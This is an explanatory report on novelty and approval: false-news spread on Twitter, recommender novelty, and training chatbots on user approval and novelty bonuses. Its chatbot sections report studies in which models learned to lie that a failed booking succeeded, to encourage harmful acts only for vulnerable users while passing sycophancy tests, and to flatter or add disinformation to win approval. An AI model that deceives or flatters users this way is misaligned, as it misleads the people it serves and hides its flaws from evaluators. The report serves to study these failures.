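The claim that falsehood spreads faster than truth comes from the best-known observational study in this area, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which followed about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. In the study, a rumour is any claim that spreads on Twitter, whether true or false, and a cascade is one original tweet with all its retweets. If ten people independently tweet the same claim and nobody retweets them, the rumour has ten cascades of one user each. The data covered 2,448 rumours, which about 3 million people tweeted or retweeted more than 4.5 million times.

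Six fact-checking websites, including Snopes and PolitiFact, supplied the verdicts. The researchers converted these to a five-point scale and counted the bottom two points as false, the top two as true and the middle one as mixed. This gave 1,699 false rumours, 490 true ones and 259 mixed. When two sites had checked the same rumour, they agreed 95% to 98% of the time, and the disagreements were all between "mixture" and a neighbouring verdict.

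To find the cascades, the researchers searched for replies that linked to a fact-check, traced each reply to the tweet it answered, and collected that tweet's retweets. They then looked for other tweets with the same picture, link or text. A detection program classified 13.2% of the accounts as bots, and the main analysis excludes them.

| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Cascades | 82,605 | 24,409 |
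| Cascades with at least one retweet | 39% | 25% |
| Users in the largest cascade | 46,895 | 1,649 |
| Retweet steps in the deepest cascade | 24 | 12 |

True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely did. Most tweets of either kind got no retweets, so these comparisons describe only the few that spread. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so large accounts don't explain the difference. Adding bots back into the data made both kinds of story spread further by about the same proportion, so bots don't explain it either.

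Vosoughi and colleagues also found that the odds of being retweeted were 71% higher for falsehoods than for true and mixed stories together, after allowing for differences between the accounts that posted them. They report this as falsehoods being 70% more likely to be retweeted, which is approximately right only if retweets are rare. If the other stories had a 10% chance of a retweet, a false one would have a chance of about 16%, making it about 60% more likely to be retweeted.

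### How the study measured novelty

Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that false stories spread because they were more novel. They tested part of this idea in four steps:

1. They picked 4,769 users who had retweeted a rumour. Of these, 3,870 had retweeted a false one and 899 a true one.
2. They drew a random sample of 24,577 tweets that people these users followed had posted in the 60 days before the retweet.
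3. A topic model, a program that learns which words tend to occur together, described every tweet as a mixture of 200 topics.
4. They compared the topics of each rumour with the topics of the earlier tweets from that user's feed.

One of their three measures was

information uniqueness = 1 − cosine similarity of the two topic mixtures

which is 0 when the mixtures are the same and 1 when they have no topic in common. Suppose there are only three topics, and a user's earlier tweets were 10% health, 60% politics and 30% sport. A rumour that is 80% health, 10% politics and 10% sport scores 0.69, and one that is 10% health, 70% politics and 20% sport scores 0.02. The other two measures apply different formulas to the same mixtures. One is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but it isn't Bayesian surprise, because it compares topics and not beliefs.

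False rumours were much more novel than true ones on all three measures. For information uniqueness, the share of false rumours above a certain score was about 46 percentage points higher than the share of true rumours.

The study found that false rumours were further than true ones from the usual topics of the people who retweeted them, which is a narrower finding than the word "novel" suggests. A topic model would give nearly the same score to the false post "Sedatives found in city tap water" and the accurate post "No sedatives found in city tap water", because they use nearly the same words. An outrageous false story about a politician would score low for anyone whose feed was already full of politics. The sample was also small, with about five earlier tweets per user to represent two months of reading.

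Vosoughi and colleagues counted emotional words in the replies to check whether users noticed the novelty. Replies to false rumours contained more words for surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones contained more for sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. They take the surprise as support for their idea. But replies to false rumours also had 13% more words of disagreement, so some of the surprise may be disbelief from people who never intended to share the story.

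None of this shows that novelty caused the spread. The novelty test included only rumours that the user had retweeted. To find out whether novelty makes people retweet, we would also need the rumours that the same users saw and ignored. If those were just as novel, novelty would not explain why they retweeted the others. Vosoughi and colleagues write that they "cannot claim that novelty causes retweets", but in the same sentence they say that novel information is more likely to be retweeted, which this comparison can't establish. Someone who invents a story can also make it disgusting, funny or flattering to one side, and any of those qualities might be what makes people share it, even if the story is also novel. An experiment could separate these effects by varying one quality at a time, and the researchers call for such experiments.

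### Larger cascades of the same shape

The study's most quoted finding is that falsehood spreads "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" than truth. These four measures overlap, because a cascade with more people in it will usually also have longer chains and more people at each step. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, therefore compared each true cascade with a randomly drawn false one of the same size, and left out cascades that had no match.

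In the matched sample, the differences in shape almost disappeared. Cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions still differed from one another when Juul and Ugander applied the method to them, so it doesn't simply erase every difference. True and false stories seem to spread in much the same way, except that each person who sees a false one is more likely to pass it on.

Small differences in infectiousness can produce big differences in size. Suppose that each person who shares a story leads R others to share it, on average. As long as R is below 1, the average cascade has

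1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

users. With R at 0.5 that is 2 users, and with R at 0.8 it is 5.

In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander says that platforms would slow true and false stories equally if they restrained accounts with many followers or flagged stories that had passed through long chains of shares. He prefers measures that make people less likely to share falsehoods in particular, such as asking them to think about accuracy before they share.

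Juul and Ugander's result does not contradict the main finding, since the false cascades in these data were larger. It is also consistent with the novelty explanation, because novelty could make a story infectious, but it is equally consistent with disgust or political loyalty doing so.

The figures for depth are also weak because Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original tweet, even if the user saw it through somebody else's retweet. To measure depth, though not to count users, Vosoughi and colleagues had to infer the chains of retweets from who followed whom and who retweeted first. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that such reconstructions rest on many assumptions and that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade. The depth of the biggest false cascades is therefore the least certain number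 in the study.

### What fact-checkers leave out

Fact-checkers pick claims that somebody doubts, so they rarely check routine news such as a notice that the water will be off on Tuesday. The 490 true rumours are therefore an unrepresentative sample of true claims, because each looked doubtful or important enough to check. The study compares false claims with true ones only among contested stories, so it doesn't show whether false news spreads faster than news in general, or how much of what people read is false.

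By contrast, an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true rumours got more shares on average than false ones, with little difference in depth. Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge this in a note, but consider the study less definitive because it was smaller and its data ended before false news became common. Those are fair points, but the platforms may also differ.

Vosoughi and colleagues tried to address the selection problem with a second sample. They ran a rumour-detecting program on 3 million tweets from June to December 2016, and three students investigated 169 rumours that none of the six websites had covered. The false ones again spread further, with 1,565 users in the largest false cascade and 128 in the largest true one. This is good evidence that the fact-checkers' choices didn't create the result. Some selection remains because the program was designed to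 find rumours, and ordinary accurate reports rarely become rumours. The sample's 13,240 cascades also came from only 169 rumours in the months around one American election.

### Low-quality news on seven platforms

Another way round the problem is to rate publishers instead of claims, so that every link to a news site can be included. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) did this for nearly 11 million posts on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, most of them from January 2024. Its quality ratings for 11,520 sites combine six sets of judgements by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. Reuters and the BBC are near the top, and Infowars is at the bottom.

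Mosleh and colleagues compared each user's posts with other posts by the same user, so that differences in popularity between users would not skew the results. On all seven platforms, users' links to lower-quality sites got more likes and reshares than their links to higher-quality sites. Pooled across the platforms, the gap in engagement between the lowest- and highest-quality sites was about 7%.

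That advantage per post is small, and high-quality sites still got far more engagement in total because people linked to them much more often. If someone's ten posts linking to high-quality sites get 100 likes each and one post linking to a low-quality site gets 107, about 90% of the likes go to the high-quality sites. The study can therefore reconcile two findings that seem to conflict: people share much more news from high-quality sites, but a given post linking to a low-quality site gets slightly more engagement.

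Right-leaning news got more engagement on right-leaning platforms and left-leaning news on left-leaning ones, with no overall advantage for either side. Lower-quality news, by contrast, got more engagement on every platform.

Mastodon is the most informative of the seven platforms because it lists posts chronologically. Its software can't have favoured low-quality links for their expected engagement, yet the gap was particularly large there. A smaller check on the messaging app Telegram gave similar results. At least part of the gap must therefore come from audiences or from how people write their posts. This fits the Facebook experiment in which a chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources.

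Ranking algorithms may still do harm. A program that learns from likes and reshares will pick up the audience's slight preference for lower-quality links and may act on it millions of times a day. X was the only platform with data on views, and lower-quality links were also seen more there. But the relation between quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the relation between quality and engagement, so on this evidence X's ranking didn't fully reproduce the audience's preference. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that X's algorithm may limit the reach of such links, or that the people who reshare them may have few followers.

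Comparing posts by the same person also doesn't rule out every other explanation. Someone might write an angry comment above a link to a dubious site and nothing above a link to Reuters, and people might like the post because of the comment. The ratings apply to whole sites, so a true story on a low-rated site counts as low quality. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube are missing because researchers can't get the necessary data.

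The gap also seems to come mainly from low engagement with good sites. Links to five well-known outlets, including Reuters and the *New York Times*, got unusually little engagement, and paywalls don't explain the overall pattern. Followers may have already seen those stories elsewhere, in which case the low engagement would partly reflect a lack of novelty. Mosleh and colleagues list novelty, negativity and moralising content as possible explanations, but they didn't measure any of these.

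### Recommenders that score novelty

Some recommender systems make novelty part of the objective. The motive is reasonable. A Beatles fan will love "Yesterday", as Castells and Jannach point out, but recommending it is of little use to someone who has known the song for years. The usual measure of an item's novelty starts from how popular it is with all users:

novelty = −log₂ (interactions with the item / all interactions)

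An interaction is a viewing, a purchase or something similar. The formula gives the surprisal of getting that item when we draw one interaction at random from the service's records. A list's novelty is the average surprisal of its items.

Under this measure, an item is novel if it is rare in the whole system, even if the user already knows it well. Researchers call the personal version unexpectedness, which measures how far a recommendation is from what this user would expect. One simple way to calculate it is to list the items the user would expect and take the share of recommendations that are not among them. Serendipity usually means that an item is both unexpected and relevant, where relevant means that the user would like it.

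Suppose that a film service recommends five titles to somebody who watches mostly heist films, and that all heist films count as expected.

| Title | Share of all viewings | Novelty | Unexpected | Relevant | Serendipitous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous heist film | 1 in 16 | 4 bits | No | Yes | No |
| Popular baking contest | 1 in 32 | 5 bits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentary about safe-makers | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
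| Forgotten heist film | 1 in 4,096 | 12 bits | No | Yes | No |
| Badly filmed opera | 1 in 16,384 | 14 bits | Yes | No | No |

The list has an average novelty of 9 bits and an unexpectedness of 3/5. The opera has the highest novelty, probably because almost nobody wants to watch it. A program that maximised novelty would fill the page with titles like it, and with brand-new titles that hardly anyone has had a chance to watch. The baking contest is the second most watched title on the list and scores only 5 bits, but it could still be a welcome discovery for this viewer.

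Castells and Jannach describe a simple correction, calculating novelty only for the relevant items. This removes the opera and lowers the average to 7.75 bits. But researchers using old records judge relevance by what users have already watched or rated, and those records lean heavily towards popular items. If the viewer never came across the documentary, the records can't show that the viewer would have liked it, so the best discoveries are the hardest to confirm without asking people.

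### What people call a happy discovery

User surveys suggest that novelty alone is a doubtful aim. Ekstrand and colleagues found in 2014 that too many unfamiliar films in a recommendation list lowered people's satisfaction with it. In a large survey of online shoppers, serendipity mattered more than novelty alone. A familiar title may help someone judge whether the rest of the list suits their taste, even if they won't watch it.

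Surveys like these depend on what people understand by serendipity. In *What Is Serendipity?*, Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) interviewed 17 people in Belgium about discoveries they had made on services such as Spotify, Instagram and Netflix. From the answers they concluded that an encounter has to meet three conditions:

- It must be fortuitous. The user wasn't looking for that item, and it was also unexpected, hard to find or an answer to a wish they hadn't noticed.
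- It must be refreshing, which means new, unusual for that user or a return to an old interest.
- It must be enriching, for example because it is intriguing, useful, inspiring or moving, and it must not also do harm.

The popularity formula does not account for several of the participants' examples. One participant was delighted when a weekly playlist of supposedly new songs included one he knew but hadn't heard for years. Another found series she had never heard of in the genre she always watched, so they were new to her but not unusual. A third enjoyed both the film *Avatar* and the series *One Piece*, but only *One Piece* felt like a discovery, because *Avatar* had been so heavily publicized.

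The third condition is the furthest from novelty. A LinkedIn user read posts that were new to him and relevant to his work, but said he wouldn't have missed them if they hadn't appeared. Others described feeds full of sensational posts or of self-help advice that made them feel worse. Many participants struggled to remember any recommendation that had improved their lives. The group was small, more than half were aged 20 to 30, and the interviewers asked specifically for interesting discoveries. The interviews are useful for understanding what the word covers, but not for estimating how often such discoveries happen.

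Binst and colleagues also cite research in which the items users called serendipitous differed considerably from those that met the researchers' definition of novel, unexpected and relevant. Experiments may therefore not have measured what users mean by serendipity. *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) presents a questionnaire meant to address this. ResQue, the questionnaire researchers have used most often, has no question about serendipity. Its designers recommend using its novelty questions instead, because they think the difference would confuse people. But someone who agrees that "The items recommended to me are novel" could be looking at either the documentary or the opera. Other researchers wrote their own questions, some about surprise and others about interest or whether users could have found the item alone, and all concluded that their systems had increased serendipity.

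To develop better questions, Binst and Smets watched 27 people use a recommender as they normally would, then had them fill in a draft questionnaire and explain how they understood each question. They reworded the draft after every nine people until the answers showed that respondents read it as intended. The final questionnaire has separate scales for the different conditions, so researchers can distinguish an unfamiliar recommendation from an enriching one. Although such interviews can show that people understand a question, they can't show that a high score predicts what someone will learn or whether they will still be glad of the discovery a month later.

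The scales also record how enriching something felt, which need not depend on whether it was true. One of the 17 participants in the earlier interviews became a vegetarian after coming across a Netflix documentary in which a twin on a vegan diet was healthier than the twin who ate meat. Binst and colleagues class this as life-changing serendipity, and they didn't have to ask whether the comparison was sound to do so. In their scheme, misinformation that leads to a bad decision counts as harmful and so can't be enriching, but users would report it that way only if they recognised it as misinformation. Someone who believed the post about sedatives could honestly call it unexpected, new and useful.

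## Training language models on audience approval

A language model trained on audience approval can learn to invent more details if invented details win approval, whereas a feed trained the same way can only choose among posts that people have already written. Companies have trained chatbots on the approval of real users, and researchers have used simulated users to study the other effects of such training.

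### Rewarding conversations that continue

On the app Chai, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used the app's records to train a reward model to predict whether a user would answer a message and whether they would request a different one. The chatbot stayed the same but wrote four candidate replies at each turn, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

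In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer. A thirty-day test compared three versions of the reward model with the plain chatbot:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits indicate what users want better than session length does, so some of the extra conversation may have been impulsive. Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement, not accuracy. Accuracy hardly matters in a chat with a fictional character, but a company could use the same method on a chatbot that people ask about medicines.

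### Simulated users who can be misled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already received safety training. After each round of conversations, training moved the chatbot towards the replies with the best ratings and away from those with the worst.

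In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them.

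Most real users presumably wouldn't reward that kind of encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who did. Even when only 2% did, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This chatbot scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

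Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot began talking users out of the trip instead.

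Williams and colleagues decided what their simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows how training on such feedback affects a model, but doesn't measure how often real people give it. The simulated users in the booking task are the least unusual, because anyone who can't see the error may at first be pleased to hear that they have a ticket.

### Hearts at Meta and thumbs at OpenAI

Meta tried training on real approval in 2025, using the heart emoji as its signal. Han and colleagues compared three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight training gave to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the 0.1 version and 28% more to the 0.3 version than to the version with no weight on hearts. Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase was only about three more per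 10,000 messages.

Both versions trained on hearts scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the one trained without them, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. Han and colleagues also warn that pushing too hard for hearts can make a chatbot repeat closing lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. The researchers recommend using predicted hearts only alongside other checks, including one for factual accuracy, because hearts mainly reflect positive tone.

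OpenAI had a more public failure that April, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users and was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

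The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It says that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. But the company calls this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

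None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy, but the results generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. That trial measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The new reward used much the same signals, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in the trial.

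OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Waiting longer for feedback would help with the false booking, because the user eventually finds out that there is no ticket, but not in cases where the user never learns that the advice was bad.

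Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to go further and offer an optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Possible measures include less regret, progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. They acknowledge that these outcomes take weeks to appear and are hard to trace to particular answers, while ratings arrive immediately.

### Competing for an audience

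El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience and then checked what else had changed. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value. El and Zou used two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained them as follows:

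1. The model read a source text and wrote two versions of a message based on it. The message was a sales pitch for a product on Amazon, a campaign statement for a political candidate or a social media post about a news article. The instructions told the model to stay faithful to the source.
2. Twenty simulated people read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all twenty. Its characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.
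3. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to write more like the version that most of the audience had chosen. In the second, text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's written thoughts.

The trained models then competed with the untrained ones on 1,024 new source texts per task. After training with text feedback, Qwen won 50.5% of the contests in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%, respectively. GPT-4o judged whether each message was harmful. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged as harmful before training, after rejection fine-tuning (RFT) and after text feedback (TF).

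| Flagged for | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TF | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism (elections) | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
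| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's disinformation fell in the same task, from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular. The other rates all rose, but some of the large percentage increases represent only a few more messages. For example, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57.1% with rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches to 15.

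Two of the comparisons in El and Zou's abstract combine results from different training runs. One pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. The other, on elections, pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged any number that wasn't in the source text, so it would flag a correct figure from elsewhere but miss a false story without numbers. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80. El and Zou had people check 20 messages for each kind of harm, and the checkers mostly agreed with GPT-4o. But that sample is too small to show how reliable GPT-4o is when it flags only one or two messages in a hundred.

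El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city. Training again made the models more popular. On average, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. Social media disinformation rose by 77.4% for Qwen with text feedback and fell in the other three cases.

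El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on real people, asking 38 participants to compare pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the test implies. It is still fair evidence that what the model learned from simulated shoppers works on real ones. El and Zou didn't ask the participants whether the pitches were accurate.

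Dishonesty explains little of Llama's success in sales. Text feedback raised its share of flagged pitches by only 0.32 percentage points. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned an even contest into a certain win, that would account for only 0.16 points of the 5.93-point gain. The model must have become more persuasive mainly in ways that GPT-4o didn't flag, perhaps through livelier writing.

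The mixed results support the claim that training for approval can increase false and inflammatory material even when the instructions forbid it. But Llama's posts became more popular and less often inaccurate, so the results don't show that popularity requires such material. The audience chose between messages without seeing the source texts, so its choices contained little information about accuracy. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and may penalise made-up claims.

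### Training models to sound warm

Developers may also train for a friendly tone because they expect users to like it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this affects accuracy. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content, and trained five models on the result. The training set was fairly small, with 3,667 pairs of messages from 1,617 conversations, according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

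The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the test. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions, since these averages are all lower.

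The difference was larger when users stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with about 7 points higher on plain questions. When users also expressed an emotion, the difference was 12.1 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any retraining would have done the same damage. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Warm answers were shorter, but a 7-point difference in error rates remained after adjusting for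 length.

The researchers suggest that warmth and avoiding contradiction go together in human writing, so a model that learns one also learns the other. That is plausible, but their definition of warmth included validating language, so some of the training examples may have directly taught the models to agree with users.

### Where the agreement comes from

Researchers often attribute sycophancy to training on human preferences, since people like chatbots that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three families of open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The models learned first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce answers that people or other judges prefer.

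The models were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The biggest increase late in training came in a stage that used a verifier to reward correct answers. During that stage, one model, OLMo 3, went from agreeing with users' opinions 81.8% of the time to 93.5%.

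In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every model trained only to predict text already deferred to claims in the user's question. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from those models but present in all the later ones. The second finding conflicts with Yang and colleagues' results, in which the earliest models gave up 59% to 78% of their correct answers under pressure. Such models aren't built for conversation, so the results may depend heavily on how researchers question them.

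Both studies suggest that removing users' ratings from training wouldn't eliminate sycophancy. But they don't show that OpenAI was wrong about its update, because the open models learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers, while OpenAI used ratings from people talking to its chatbot.

### Mistaking tact for flattery

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that some tests for sycophancy penalise a useful trait. Receptiveness means using language that shows a willingness to consider another person's view, even when disagreeing with it. A receptive reply to someone worried about sedatives in the tap water might begin, "I can see why that headline alarmed you", before explaining that the story is false. Tests for "social sycophancy" check for validation, indirectness, a positive tone and acceptance of the user's framing, so they may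 penalise this reply even though it corrects the mistake.

The researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Among replies that found the poster in the wrong, the more receptive ones scored higher for social sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.64. A language model then rewrote human replies to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

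In an experiment, 200 people rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. They also thought the person asking would be more likely to listen. Participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong had the same preferences. For replies originally written by language models, which were already fairly receptive, the improvement was only 0.13 points. These ratings are a form of approval, and nobody tested whether people who receive such replies do listen. But both versions gave the same verdict, so participants weren't just rewarding agreement.

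The objection applies to one of Yang and colleagues' three tests, the one that measured social sycophancy. It doesn't apply to the warm models' wrong answers to medical questions or to a chatbot that invents a booking, because those are errors however polite the model is.

Isley and colleagues also tested whether a model can become more receptive without becoming more lenient towards the user. They presented each conflict once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account of other people's behaviour, and compared the verdicts. A score of 0.5 means the model favoured neither version, and a higher score means it was more lenient towards the user. Telling the models to be more receptive raised the score from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models instead answered first and then revised only the tone, they became much more receptive,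 but their scores were only 0.48 and 0.50.

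## Training language models with novelty bonuses

In mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, developers can avoid rewarding pleasant but wrong answers by using a verifier, a program that compares each result with the known solution. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Accuracy usually rises, but the model can end up with fewer ways of solving problems. Some developers therefore add a bonus for unusual answers, much like the intrinsic rewards that encourage agents to explore.

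### How training on correct answers narrows a model

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, and each answer gets

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

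Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 60% of its attempts and by geometry in 3%. A group of eight attempts will contain about five algebraic solutions and usually no geometric one. Training makes algebra more likely, and geometry can become less likely just because it wasn't sampled. This doesn't hurt the model on this problem, but it will on a problem that only geometry can solve.

To detect this, researchers report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, alongside the average accuracy of single attempts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with plain GRPO. Between steps 120 and 260, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 41.0%, while pass@k fell from 65.2% to 61.6%. (They give the earlier figure as 65.8%, but the six scores average 65.2%.)

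The loss was larger for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write database queries. Before training, at least one of 16 attempts was correct for 94.6% of the questions in the Spider benchmark. After training, this fell to 82.9%, even though the accuracy of the model's single most likely query rose from 69.0% to 74.7%.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of reasoning disappear during training. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on worked solutions to logic puzzles, then rewarded it for correct answers. On hard mathematics problems, the reward stage cut the number of tentative ideas from 2.0 to 0.6 per answer, and the number of abandoned approaches from 0.41 to 0.08. Calculation and checking increased. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once a model usually picks the right approach to its training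 puzzles, detours rarely change the result, so training removes them. But pass@32 on the mathematics problems still rose from 23% to 29%, so a narrower style of reasoning doesn't always mean the model solves fewer problems.

### Three ways to reward unusual answers

The simplest approach is to ask how improbable the model itself found its answer. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, average the surprisal of the answer's T tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

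B = −(1/T) × Σ log (probability the model gave to the token)

reward = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × B)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With κ at 3, the part in brackets can't exceed a third of the size of the task reward, so the bonus can't turn a penalty into a reward. The factor α sets how quickly an answer reaches that cap, and ω is a weight that falls during training.

Dai and colleagues first tried counting how often each kind of answer had occurred. They converted every answer into a short code, but most answers got the same code or a similar one, so the counts couldn't separate different lines of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues count in a different way, using a network that predicts coin flips:

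1. Each time the model reaches a state, meaning the problem plus the text written so far, the software flips 20 coins and records them as 1 or −1.
2. A separate network learns to predict the flips from the state.
3. If a state has occurred once, the network can memorise its flips, and the squares of its outputs average 1. If it has occurred n times, with new flips each time, the best prediction is the average of those flips, and the squares average about 1/n.

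Like other pseudo-counts, the estimates also cover states that have never occurred before. The software then filters them. In mathematics it keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest values, drops isolated spikes, and removes material such as computer code, repetition and rare characters. It combines the rest into one bonus per answer and compares it with the bonuses of the other answers in the group:

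exploration = max(0, (bonus − group average) / group standard deviation)

new advantage = old advantage + γ × exploration

The weight γ is at most 0.4 with GRPO. The amount added to an advantage is capped at half of that advantage's absolute value.

Maniparambil and colleagues give the bonus only to correct answers. They measure novelty with a frozen copy of the model from before the reward stage, because the current model's idea of what is unusual would drift during training. The novelty score s is the average surprisal of the 100 most surprising tokens. An average over the whole answer would hardly differ between answers, because most of an answer's roughly 25,000 tokens are predictable formatting and connecting words. The reward is

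reward = r + 0.1 × z if the answer is correct, and r if it is wrong

where z is the number of standard deviations by which s exceeds the average for correct answers to the same problem, limited to between −2 and 2.

### Four answers to one problem

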